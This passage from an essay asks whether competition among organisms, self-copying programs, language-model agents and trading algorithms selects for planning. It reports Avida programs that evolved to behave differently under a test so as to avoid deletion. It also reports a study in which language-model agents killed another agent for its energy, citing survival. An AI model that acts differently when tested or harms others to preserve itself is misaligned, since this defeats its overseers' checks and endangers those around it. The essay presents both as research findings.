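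In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) calls the four kinds deliberate oversimplifications and admits that he had said little about how one could evolve into the next. He suggests that there were creatures in between. A rat that falls ill once after eating something avoids that taste from then on. It behaves as though it had thought about the consequences, but it relies on a built-in readiness to link taste with sickness, and an experimenter can easily trick it. Dennett calls this a cheap substitute for a model of the world. Such substitutes are a problem for step 2 of the conjecture because an animal that has them gains less from planning.

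Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, checks the ladder against what biologists know about living animals. Learning that one event predicts another is extremely common, and even a nematode worm with 302 neurons can do it. Learning by trial and error is less evenly spread across animal groups. Bees and crabs can do it, but nobody has reported it in millipedes, and it probably evolved several times. He thinks testing actions in imagination is much more demanding. People can do it, and some mammals and birds might, but he doesn't think it's completely clear that any nonhuman animal can.

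Dennett has sometimes counted fish as Popperian because they use information to filter out some actions before trying them. Godfrey-Smith objects that such a filter need not assess consequences. Selection has produced planners many times by Dennett's looser standard, but perhaps only rarely if planners must assess consequences.

An experiment with New Caledonian crows, which are famous for using tools, shows how much an animal can learn without meeting the stricter standard. An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch could learn to expect fruit on windy days, and it could also realise that it can shake the branch itself. The psychologist Alex Taylor and colleagues gave crows a puzzle box that could be solved with a similar inference. Two-year-old children solved it this way but the crows did not, although they learned to repeat actions that had earned them food.

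Flexible behaviour in a broader sense appears in more than one lineage. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* points out that complex nervous systems arose separately in vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods (the group that includes insects and crabs).

The equipment for planning could have evolved before any animal planned. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, identify five ways of organising a nervous system, each of which made new abilities possible:

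| Organisation | Examples | Some abilities it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered network with no brain | Jellyfish, hydra | Getting used to a stimulus, simple associations |
| Central brain, with signals mostly flowing one way | Flatworms | Combining several senses, generalising |
| Loops that feed results back in | Insects | Short-term memory, simple prediction of an action's effects |
| Many loops working in parallel | Vertebrates, octopuses | Detailed prediction over different timescales |
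| Control over the brain's own processing | Humans | Reorganising how one thinks to suit the task |

Barron and colleagues argue that each change spread because it did existing jobs more efficiently, since evolution cannot select a change for benefits that only distant descendants will get. For example, linking ten organs directly to one another takes 45 connections, but linking each to a central brain takes 10. A loop lets an animal use the same neurons several times instead of growing more. They offer these as possible explanations, because brains don't fossilise.

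If this account is right, gradual improvement can produce a planner even though half a planning procedure may be useless, because a lineage first acquires most of the parts for other reasons. Something similar could happen with AI products if firms compete to make computing cheaper or to give their systems better memory, and so make planning feasible.

None of this means that evolution naturally leads to planning. Barron and colleagues describe the changes as "cumulative but not progressive". A nematode can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and a honeybee can find its way around after only a few short learning flights.

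### Replaying an old escape or imagining a new one

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) investigated where planning would help an animal survive. In their simulation, a prey animal has to cross a 15-by-15 grid to reach safety. A predator starts at a random place and moves one and a half times as fast as the prey on average. It heads for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves more or less at random.

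In one version, the prey plans each step by imagining sequences of moves by itself and the predator, estimating how well each would turn out, and choosing its next step accordingly. Mugan and MacIver let it search 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 imagined states. With four directions to choose from, even 5,000 states cover only about six moves, since 4<sup>6</sup> is 4,096. Safety is at least fourteen moves away, and covering that many would take about 268 million states (4<sup>14</sup>), so the prey can't plan its whole journey.

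In the other version, the prey acts from habit. It chooses among complete paths that led to safety in the past, favouring those with the best record, and follows the chosen path to the end whatever the predator does.

The first test represented open water with a grid that had no obstacles. The prey could see only one to five squares ahead. It survived more often when it could see further, and at long range it also gained more from searching more states. Yet the habit-follower did about as well as the best planner at every range. The successful escapes were nearly all alike because the prey kept to the edge of the grid, as many real animals do when they sense danger. Once that route had been found, the prey could reuse it without planning.

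For the land tests, Mugan and MacIver added obstacles and let the prey see any distance unless something was in the way. They measured clutter by its entropy,

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

where *q* is the share of squares with an obstacle on them. They generated 20 landscapes at each of ten levels of clutter. In terms of *q*, the results were as follows:

| Terrain | Entropy | Squares blocked | Survival |
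|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0 to 0.3 | Up to about 5% | No significant difference |
| Patchy | 0.4 to 0.6 | About 8 to 15% | Planner clearly ahead |
| Dense | 0.7 to 0.9 | About 19 to 32% | No significant difference |

Planning made little difference in open or dense terrain because successful escapes followed much the same few routes each time. In patchy terrain, the prey usually had several routes that might work, and the best one depended on what the predator did next. The planner hid and waited behind obstacles and lured the predator round the wrong side. The habit-follower died more often because it couldn't change its path when the predator changed direction.

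The planner also needed time to act. Animals can see roughly a hundred times further in air than in water, where a fish often has about a second to react. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's view to a few squares in the landscapes with the most varied escape routes, it made fatal mistakes because it couldn't see which of several possible futures was coming. Planning with short sight worked about as well as habit with long sight.

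Another simulated prey followed habit in poorly connected parts of the landscape and planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected ones, where it had more routes to choose from. It survived about as often as the one that always planned. Like the Sokoban network's selective circling, this reduces the computation needed for planning.

Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land, around 380 million years ago, may have helped planning to evolve in vertebrates. Their simulation measures how much planning helps prey that can already plan, which is the product *pb* in the earlier comparison of planners and habit-followers, but it does not simulate evolution. It also leaves out the cost *c*, since the prey imagines 5,000 states without penalty and the predator waits while it thinks. The prey has a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chooses its moves. A real animal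 has to learn both, and it plans worse when it gets them wrong.

The comparison between planning and habit is unfair in two opposite ways. It favors habit because the habit-follower's paths came from the planner's successful escapes. Mugan and MacIver chose this method so that a difference in knowledge couldn't explain the results, but it makes habit's draw with planning in open water less impressive. The comparison also handicaps habit because the habit-follower could only follow a script. A fixed policy can normally respond to events, with rules such as "if the predator comes round the left of the bush, go right", and a well-trained set of such rules might have made up much of the difference in patchy terrain. The study therefore shows that planning beats a rigid script in patchy terrain, which is weaker support for step 2 than a win over the best available habits would be.

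Living animals fit the results only roughly. Big cats and birds of prey use cover cleverly when they hunt, and patchy land is common in savannas and places such as Botswana's Okavango Delta. Octopuses and jumping spiders, the invertebrates that show the strongest evidence of planning, have unusually sharp sight. Many reptiles also live on land and see well, but biologists have found little evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver suggest that reptiles' brains may be too small or too slow, which would mean that *c* was too high for them even where *pb* was large.

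They also think mammals probably first planned in calmer situations. An animal new to an area might work out a route that avoids a predator's den and, after using it for a while, follow it by habit. It would stop planning at that point, as the simulated agent did once it had learned to walk straight down a corridor.

### What better learning costs

Breeding experiments give some idea of the drawback that the simulation leaves out, although they select for larger brains or faster learning rather than for planning. The biologist Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies for brain size relative to body size. They could weigh a brain only after the fish was dead, so they let each pair breed first and then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains.

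Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) report in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* that after two generations of selection for brain size, large-brained female fish were better at learning whether two or four symbols marked the side of the tank with food. But large-brained fish also had fewer offspring and smaller guts. In *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2015) report a 9% difference in brain size, with guts 8% smaller in large-brained females and 20% smaller in large-brained males. The large-brained fish didn't make up for this by eating more or digesting their food better. Young large-brained females grew more slowly, although large-brained and small-brained adults reached the same size.

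The biologists Sue Healy and Candy Rowe questioned whether the females had really learned better. Small-brained fish might, for instance, have eaten less during training and so had less chance to connect the symbols with food. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the training food was the only food available and every fish ate it. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, later found that large-brained males were quicker to learn their way through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports no link between brain size and the way females learned when the rewarded choice kept switching, even though the difference in brain size had grown to about 15% by then.

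Larger brains improved survival among female guppies but not among males. In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) put 800 guppies in each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of large- and small-brained fish of each sex. Seven weeks later they added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. After another thirteen weeks, 50.2% of large-brained females were alive, compared with 43.6% of small-brained ones. For males the figures were 38.3% and 40.0%, which is no real difference. Large-brained males are more colourful, so predators may have found them more easily, cancelling any benefit of being cleverer.

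The females' survival was about 15% higher in relative terms. If only survival and number of offspring mattered, having 13% fewer offspring would cancel that advantage. Selection could therefore favour larger brains where there are many predators and smaller brains where it is safer.

Better learning seems to have drawbacks in fruit flies too. *The quick are the dead* (Madden, Langley and colleagues, 2018) summarises experiments in which flies bred for better learning lived shorter lives and competed less well as larvae. This matters for the conjecture because larvae compete directly for food, so selection for better learning made these flies worse at winning a resource. *Adaptation to Abundant Low Quality Food Improves the Ability to Compete* notes that breeding flies for fast development or resistance to disease also made them weaker competitors.

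Drawbacks like these may explain why most animals are only moderately good at learning. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* lists two other possible explanations. Selection may not favour better learning, or a population may lack the kind of inherited variation that selection needs.

*What are the costs of learning?* (Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues, 2019) found much smaller costs in *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae. Over ten generations, the researchers had bred wasps that were quick to learn which colour went with a pupa. They then looked for *constitutive* costs, which an animal bears for being able to learn, even if it never does. These costs are like the planner's *c*, and are separate from the extra cost each time the animal learns something.

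The quick learners were as large as ordinary wasps and had as much fat and as many eggs and offspring. Their other kinds of memory were no worse. Their lifespans weren't significantly different either, but that result is less conclusive. The best estimate was that quick learners died at a 22% higher rate, with an uncertainty range from 12% lower to 69% higher, so learning quickly could still shorten their lives substantially.

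Liefting and colleagues also stopped selecting some of the wasps and tested them 22 generations later. They kept about two-thirds of the advantage of wasps that the researchers had continued to select occasionally. The slow decline suggests that quick learning has a small disadvantage. However, the wasps lived in comfortable conditions, and the main disadvantage in nature may be different. Learning takes time, an animal performs badly while it learns, and a wasp that draws conclusions quickly can learn something false.

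Madden and colleagues raised pheasants from hatching and taught them that food was behind a certain colour or in a certain place. They then swapped the rewarded and unrewarded choices and measured how quickly each bird adjusted, which is a common test of flexibility. Afterwards they released the birds on a farm in Devon, where 76 of the 154 birds in the analysis were still alive about two months later. The survivors had been roughly 30% slower to adjust than the birds that died.

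This is a correlation, and a fairly weak one. It pointed the same way in both years of the study, but when the researchers analysed the years separately, it was statistically significant only in the first. Flexible birds might also have died for some reason other than their flexibility. They tended to be more exploratory, for instance, although exploration by itself didn't predict survival. Quick initial learning went with better survival in heavy birds and worse survival in light ones.

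Madden and colleagues' most interesting explanation is that inflexibility was useful on this farm. The researchers had put out feeders full of grain, so a bird could find one, stick to it and learn the hiding places nearby. A bird that kept trying alternatives would meet more predators. They warn that this may apply only to managed land. But many AI products also work in surroundings that people have deliberately made predictable, and a system that keeps looking for a better way to fill in the same form is probably not worth paying for.

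### Competing without a brain

Some animals have lost much of the nervous system their ancestors had. A young sea squirt swims like a tadpole and uses a simple brain to find a place to settle. It then attaches itself to a rock, breaks down its tail and most of its brain, and spends the rest of its life filtering food from the water. Selection shaped this loss, although it happens within one lifetime, and the adult keeps only the nerves it still needs.

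Myxozoans, microscopic parasites descended from relatives of jellyfish, lost their nervous systems over evolutionary time. Sponges may have lost theirs too. Godfrey-Smith explains that some evidence suggests comb jellies, which have nerves, branched off before sponges, which don't. If so, either nervous systems evolved twice or sponges lost theirs.

Barron and colleagues expect lineages to have difficulty reversing a major change in their nervous systems, because an older kind of nervous system can't easily do what the newer one does. Judging by the parasites, this seems to hold only as long as the animal still needs those functions. A parasite that lives surrounded by food doesn't need to see, chase or remember much, and keeping unused nervous tissue could take a lot of energy. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy.

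Bacteria and plants never evolved brains. Bacteria can detect and respond to food and poisons, and *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) proposes a way to use their genes to identify species that are likely to behave in complex ways. But a bacterium can divide in well under an hour, so a population can produce a great many variants while a slower organism is still learning. A bacterium that took longer to divide because it was growing the equipment to think would leave fewer descendants, like the slower of Godfrey-Smith's two dividing organisms.

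Plants outweigh animals many times over, and they compete hard for light, water and minerals. A beech tree spends decades growing a trunk whose main use is to hold its leaves above those of its neighbours. If all the trees in a wood stayed at half the height, they would get about as much light with much less timber, but any tree that grew taller would shade the rest. Selection has produced a long, resource-intensive contest for light among organisms that cannot predict anything.

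## Self-copying programs that competed for computer time

Programs can compete for processor time much as trees compete for light. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, by the ecologist Ray (1991), describes Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and nobody chooses which ones survive.

Tierra's memory holds about 60,000 instructions. Ray started it with a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself. Every program gets short turns on the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper begins deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors move up the queue. Programs can't overwrite one another, but they can read and run one another's code. Variation comes from random errors, including roughly one flipped bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

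Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. The original program used short markers to find its own end and its copying routine, and a single flipped bit could turn the routine's marker into an end marker. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could run a neighbour's. Other types followed:

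| Program | Instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | Copied itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copied itself and kept out the 45-instruction parasite |
| New parasite | 51 | Got past the resistant host's defence |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Made parasites' processors copy it |
| Social program | 61 | Copied itself only beside similar programs |
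| Cheater | 27 | Captured processors passing between social programs |

Hosts and the first parasites could coexist indefinitely. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. Lewontin's rule allows this kind of lasting mixture because the parasites' advantage depends on how common parasites are.

Programs also became much more efficient. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray reported a 22-instruction program that copied itself in 146 processor steps, compared with 839 for the original. Programs shrank partly because Ray gave them equal turns, which favoured short ones. When he made turns proportional to program length, programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then jumped to between 400 and 800.

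The hyper-parasites literally sought resources. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code put the hyper-parasite's location and size into the parasite's processor, and from then on the parasite copied the hyper-parasite. Another program evolved a way to double its share of processor time. None of these programs could predict anything, so they sought resources without steps 1 and 2 of the conjecture.

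Competition in Tierra also raised the cost of planning, *c*, as programs became faster. Spending 50 extra steps comparing options before each copy would slow the original program by 6% but the 22-instruction program by 34%. Planning also had little benefit, since memory was uniform and processor time arrived in regular turns.

### Paying programs to find their way

Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown designed Avida in 1993, inspired by Tierra. Avida's programs also copy themselves with errors, but researchers can reward them for particular tasks by letting them run faster, so they reproduce sooner. This mixes the two kinds of selection, since people decide what earns a reward but don't choose which programs to copy.

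In *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior*, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013) rewarded programs for following a path of food. They ran 50 populations of up to 3,600 programs each. Most programs that followed a path to its end detected the end by stepping off it, which reduced their reward. In one population, however, a program evolved that turned back just before stepping off the end of paths with right turns.

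The program was counting its steps, although its behavior looked like foresight. When the researchers lengthened a path, it still turned back at about the old distance. On an unfamiliar path with left turns, it went the wrong way at the first corner and failed to reproduce.

Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning*, made a stored route less useful. Their trails contained numbers that meant "left" or "right", and the numbers changed for every newborn program. A program could do well by learning what they meant during its life, but it could also manage without learning:

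| Strategy | What the program did | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Path prediction | Followed an inherited sequence of moves | 7–14% |
| Error recovery | Always turned the same way first, and went back if that was wrong | 78–84% |
| Imprinting | Learned the signs once | 97–99% |
| Relearning | Learned them again whenever they changed | 95–97% |

(The relearners' score comes from trails where the signs swapped meaning partway.)

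Learning evolved in 7% of the populations in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Pontes and colleagues suggest that error recovery was often good enough, and that learners' longer code was slower and easier for mutations to break. If copying speed were proportional to the score, a learner scoring 98% would lose to a program scoring 81% once the learner's code took more than 21% longer to run. Memory was not the obstacle, since cutting each program's working memory from 26 numbers to 2 made no significant difference to how often relearning evolved.

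When learning did evolve, it built on simpler behaviour. In one line of descent, a single mutation raised the score from 81% to 98% by connecting error recovery to a routine for storing signs. The program's ancestors had carried that routine for generations without using it. Parts of a complicated procedure can therefore persist, unused and harmless, until a mutation connects them. But learning never evolved when the first turns were unpredictable, because the programs never acquired the simpler behaviours it needed.

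Even the relearners did not plan. They could correct a wrong turn only after taking it, which makes them Skinnerian creatures in Dennett's scheme. They were goal-directed in a weak sense, since they returned to the trail after leaving it. A planner would have had even less information than Mugan and MacIver's short-sighted prey, because a program could sense only the square it occupied.

### Evolving to pass a test

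*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how Ofria tried to stop Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so that he could study how they coped with high mutation rates. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then rose again. Programs had evolved that did not reproduce when given the test's unchanging inputs but reproduced quickly once back in the population.

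The test had removed fast copiers that behaved the same way everywhere and spared those that happened to behave differently under test. We would call such behavior deception in a person, but no program needed a model of Ofria or of the test's purpose. Ofria made the test conditions more like the programs' normal environment, which helped but did not solve the problem. He solved it by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and deleting programs that would have outpaced their ancestors.

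The case makes it less reassuring that breeders can refuse to copy systems with an unwelcome trait, because they can do so only when they detect the trait.

### Copying code from random programs

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program himself, and Avida's experimenters also started with a program that could reproduce. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues instead started with 131,072 random strings of 64 bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the halves, without scoring or rewarding any of them. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying code took over the population within 16,000 rounds.

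They concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs interacted and modified themselves. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, corrected this using a new method that detects individual copiers before they spread. Interaction was necessary for copiers to spread, but it wasn't an especially good way of finding them. With interacting programs, the first copier appeared after about 5 million programs on average, compared with 450,000 for randomly generated strings in which about half the bytes were instructions.

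Random search works here because very short copiers exist. In a variant of another simple language, the shortest copier the 2024 team could write was 25 bytes long, and no copier appeared in billions of program runs. The chance that 25 random bytes match one particular program is 1 in 256<sup>25</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>60</sup>. Other programs of that length might also copy themselves, but the odds are still poor. A useful planner would probably need to be much longer, so selection would have to assemble it from simpler parts, as it assembled the learners in Avida.

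### Why these worlds have not produced planners

None of the programs in these experiments planned, and a lack of computing power is at most part of the reason. One of Ray's runs lasted 15 billion instructions, a number that one set-up in *Computational Life* could execute in about five seconds.

Copying errors are another obstacle. At Ray's usual error rates, an 80-instruction program has an error in about one of every 12 to 31 copies, whereas a 1,000-instruction planner would average 0.4 to 1 error per copy. Ray found that communities became unstable, and often died out, when mutations affected at least half the individuals in each generation. Many errors are harmless, and an experimenter can lower the error rate, but doing so slows evolution.

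The biggest obstacle to evolving planning was probably that simple tricks worked so well. A parasite didn't need to carry its own copying routine, and a program on a trail could try one direction and then the other. Planning might be more useful where habits fail more often, and competitors can help create those conditions. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (2013) describes predators and prey in Avida that evolved in response to each other, with some populations cycling through different behaviours rather than only improving one. The evidence so far supports the modest claim that Avida can occasionally evolve learning, though Pontes (2021) is optimistic that it could eventually evolve general intelligence.

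More recently, *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write the variants for Core War, a game in which short programs try to crash one another in shared memory. Each new program had to compete against all the earlier ones. Separate runs converged on similar behaviour, and the programs became good against opponents in general. The programs themselves didn't need to plan, though, because the language model could do any planning when it wrote them.

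### Populations that could reason from the start

Language models can also be the competitors. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put them on a 30-by-30 grid where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150. An agent died when its energy reached zero. Agents could also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but gave no goal.

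In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other source. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, both Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, and the other five models, including two Claude models, in none. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per model, so the rates are very rough. Describing the situation as a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%.

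Before one attack, an agent wrote that taking the other agent's energy might be its only way to survive. If that explanation reflects how the model chose its action, it is instrumental reasoning, and no program in Tierra or Avida did anything close to that. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to the models' original training on large amounts of data. Selection within the simulated world did not produce it, since the two agents had no ancestors there, and even in the runs with reproduction, all the agents used the same model and initial instructions.

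Other simulations do include inherited differences. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents know how much energy and life they have left, and their offspring inherit their personality traits with small changes. In its logs, one agent took energy from another, which took some back and said it was defending itself. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) starts with eight agents of different moral types, and in its basic scenario some types die out. The simulation lasts 80 steps and agents live for at most 20, so selection has little time to do more than filter the types the researchers wrote.

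*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) has the design that best isolates selection. Its 20 agents all run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their written instructions. Each starts with 1,000 units of money. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it, with an altered copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a comparison condition, two agents chosen at random are replaced each round, and the agents whose instructions are copied are also chosen at random. Any difference between the conditions should therefore come from selection and not just from the way a language model tends to rewrite instructions.

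Over 25 rounds, the comparison condition replaces 50 agents, or two and a half times the population, whereas Grabowski and colleagues' step-counter had about 11,200 generations to evolve. Even a much longer run of the market could only select instructions. If the profitable instructions came to include planning further ahead, the ability to follow them would still have come from Claude's training.

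So these populations can't show selection turning tools into planners, but they can show whether agents that reason do better than agents that follow a fixed strategy. In the simulated job market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), seven of eight language models won a larger share of the work than either of two fixed strategies. GPT-5 took 14.2%, compared with 7.1% for a strategy that specialised and 5.2% for one that always bid 80% of the budget on the best-paid jobs. The exception, Llama 4 Maverick, took 3.7%. The fixed strategies were crude, and a trained policy that adjusted its bids might have closed much of the gap. Market share also leaves out what each model cost to run.

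## Algorithmic trading: whether competition rewarded speed or strategic depth

A financial market is a harder test for a planner than a simulated job market where its rivals were two crude strategies, because trading firms have spent decades improving their automatic rules. Traders who profit have more money to trade with, and those who keep losing drop out. This is mostly ecosystem selection because nobody has to decide who survives, although clients who move their savings from one fund to another act more like breeders.

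### Whether markets need their traders to think

In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can preserve profitable business practices even if no one knows why they are profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random. If only one road has petrol stations, eventually only the cars on that road will still be moving, and an observer could easily conclude that their drivers had planned well. Alchian didn't deny that firms try to plan, but he thought economists often didn't need to assume this to predict which practices would survive.

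Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested a similar idea in 1993 with "zero-intelligence" traders, computer programs that made bids and offers at random. Each buyer had a value for the good, each seller had a cost, and the only rule was that nobody could trade at a loss. These markets achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as markets of human traders, and prices moved towards the level that supply and demand predict. Without the rule, prices fluctuated widely and the market did much worse. Dave Cliff later showed that even with the rule, prices settle near the predicted level only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical.

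The experiment shows that a market can work well without intelligent traders, but it doesn't rule out that intelligence would give an individual trader an advantage. A clever trader among random ones could probably have made a lot of money.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which traders end up with the money. Suppose two traders bet every day on an event that happens 60% of the time. Trader A believes the chance is 60%, trader B believes it is 50%, and each divides all their money between the two outcomes in proportion to these beliefs. The logarithm of A's wealth relative to B's then grows on average by

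$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020$$

per day. If A starts with 1% of the money, A will typically have half of it after about 228 days.

This assumes that both traders reinvest everything. If A spends 3% of their wealth each day on research and B spends nothing, this lowers A's daily growth by about 0.030 (−ln 0.97), and A falls behind B despite being right. The research pays off only if it costs less than about 2% of A's wealth a day. Blume and Easley proved more generally that traders with accurate beliefs win when all traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome. When some bets are unavailable, a trader with mistaken beliefs can survive, or even drive out an accurate one, for example by saving more.

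The result favours accuracy, which is different from planning. A program with the number 0.6 stored in it would do as well as A without paying for research.

### A race over an outdated price

Competition has rewarded speed most clearly in high-frequency trading, where programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Much of this trading consists of races over prices that have just gone out of date. For example, a firm's offer to sell 200 shares at £10.00 on the London Stock Exchange goes out of date if the price of a closely related asset suddenly rises elsewhere, making the shares worth £10.01.

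1. The news reaches several firms' computers at almost the same time.
2. Rival firms' programs send orders to buy at £10.00. The program that made the offer sends a message to withdraw it.
3. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, generally in the order they arrive.
4. If a buying order comes first, its sender gets the shares for £2 less than they are worth. If the withdrawal comes first, nobody does. Everyone else gets a message that they were too late.

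Ordinary market data records only the orders that have an effect, so researchers previously could not see the traders who lost a race. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used the full record of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts, for 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the hundred largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for about 22% of the trading volume in these stocks. The average race was worth about £2, which adds up to over £1,000 per stock per day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

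A typical winner beats the first loser by only about 5 to 10 millionths of a second, so a program that spent an extra 10 millionths comparing options would usually lose a race it would otherwise have won. Better judgement would help somewhat, since about 20% of races turned out to be unprofitable one second later, but a program can't wait to find out which ones. It does best with an answer prepared in advance, such as buying whenever a related price rises by more than a certain amount. In terms of the earlier comparison of planners and habit-followers, *c* here includes nearly everything the planner could have won.

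Some races were so close that luck decided them. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, but random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner's message ahead.

Six firms won 82% of the races but also accounted for 87% of the losses, so their dominance partly reflects how often they took part. But being faster does seem to pay. Aquilina and colleagues cite a study of Swedish data in which faster high-frequency firms earned significantly more than slower ones.

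### Where the planning went

The programs that win these races react by rule, and the firms that own them do the planning. Firms have built microwave links between financial centres, leased space next to exchanges and even on their rooftops, and moved trading rules from software into hardware. In about a decade, the usual measure of speed went from thousandths of a second to millionths and sometimes billionths. An engineer who proposes a microwave link may spend months predicting how much time it will save and whether the profits will cover its cost.

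These firms also gathered resources as a means to an end, which is the third step of the conjecture, but people did the instrumental reasoning. A faster program won more races, and its owners used the profits to make it faster still, for example by buying better cables. The program itself did not have to start seeking resources for this cycle to continue.

Speed is worth so much largely because of the exchanges' rules. If an exchange collected orders and processed them together in an auction every tenth of a second, an advantage of 10 millionths of a second would matter only when news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which is one time in 10,000. Traders who had all seen the news would have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. The races now act like a tax of about £5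 on every £100,000 of trading outside them.

People can therefore change what an ecosystem selects for even when they don't choose the winners. The change would not necessarily favor planning, because a tenth of a second is still very little time for computation.

### When thinking takes longer than the opportunity lasts

Traders based on language models, which reason about each decision, have entered markets where fixed programs already work well. Letting them trade without human review removes one delay, but the model's reasoning then becomes the slow step. In *Agents Are Not Algorithms*, Cheng, Granger and colleagues (2026), from the University of Toronto and the Royal Bank of Canada, tested how much this delay matters. They put agents based on leading language models into a simulated market that kept moving while the agents reasoned, and varied both the amount of reasoning and the speed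 of the market.

Each agent had to choose among *tenders*, which are time-limited offers to trade a large quantity at a set price. An agent that accepts an offer to buy a block of shares then has to sell them in the market without driving the price down too far. Choosing a tender requires judgement about whether the offer is worth taking, while selling the shares mostly requires well-timed orders.

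More reasoning helped the agents choose tenders and make some decisions about how to trade in response to conditions. But agents that reasoned more got stuck with shares they hadn't sold in time and tried to accept tenders that had already expired. The net effect depended on the speed of the market.

For example, suppose ten seconds of reasoning improves an agent's expected profit on an offer by £50, and each second of delay costs £2 because prices move. The reasoning then costs £20, for a net gain of £30. If prices moved three times as fast, the same agent would lose £60 by reasoning for ten seconds, more than the £50 it gained, and would do better to follow a rule.

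Cheng and colleagues also compared the agents with a fixed algorithm that made every decision by rule. The agents became competitive with it when their only task was to judge the tenders, with calculations prepared beforehand and fixed code selling off the shares. This division of work resembles that of the prey animal, which planned at junctions and followed habit elsewhere. The result modestly supports step 2, because the best use of reasoning left the agents with little of the work and brought them roughly level with a program that didn't reason.

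A firm that adopted this design would still have a planner in its system, and might use the planner more as models got faster. If the same ten seconds of reasoning took one second, the cost in the faster market would fall from £60 to £6. But the fixed algorithm can improve too, especially if its designers use language models to write it.

*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes evaluating trading agents by examining records of their decisions to find how much of their reasoning turns into profit, rather than ranking them by ability. This would come closer to measuring *pb* − *c* than most comparisons of trading agents do.

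### Learning to hold back

Besides being first, traders who use the same information over and over can profit by not competing too hard. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that simple learning programs often do this without communicating.

In the simulated market, a few speculators know what an asset is worth, while other traders place random orders, known as noise. A market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of these orders. Some other investors respond to the price but ignore news about the asset's value. When one speculator buys, the price rises for the others.

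Suppose two speculators know that an asset is worth £12 more than its usual price, there is no noise, and each unit they order raises the price by £1. Their profits depend on how much each of them orders:

| Situation | A orders | B orders | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4 | 4 | £8 | £16 | £16 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | £6 | £18 | £18 |
| Only B holds back | 4.5 | 3 | £7.50 | £20.25 | £13.50 |

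This is another prisoner's dilemma, so a self-interested speculator will hold back only if ordering too much loses it money later. If A orders too much and B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A gains £2.25 immediately and then loses £2 in each of those rounds. At the experiments' discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about £3.70 today, which is more than A gained.

The learning programs used Q-learning, the method that kept some learners cooperating with their past selves. After each round, a program updated its estimate of how good an order was in a given situation:

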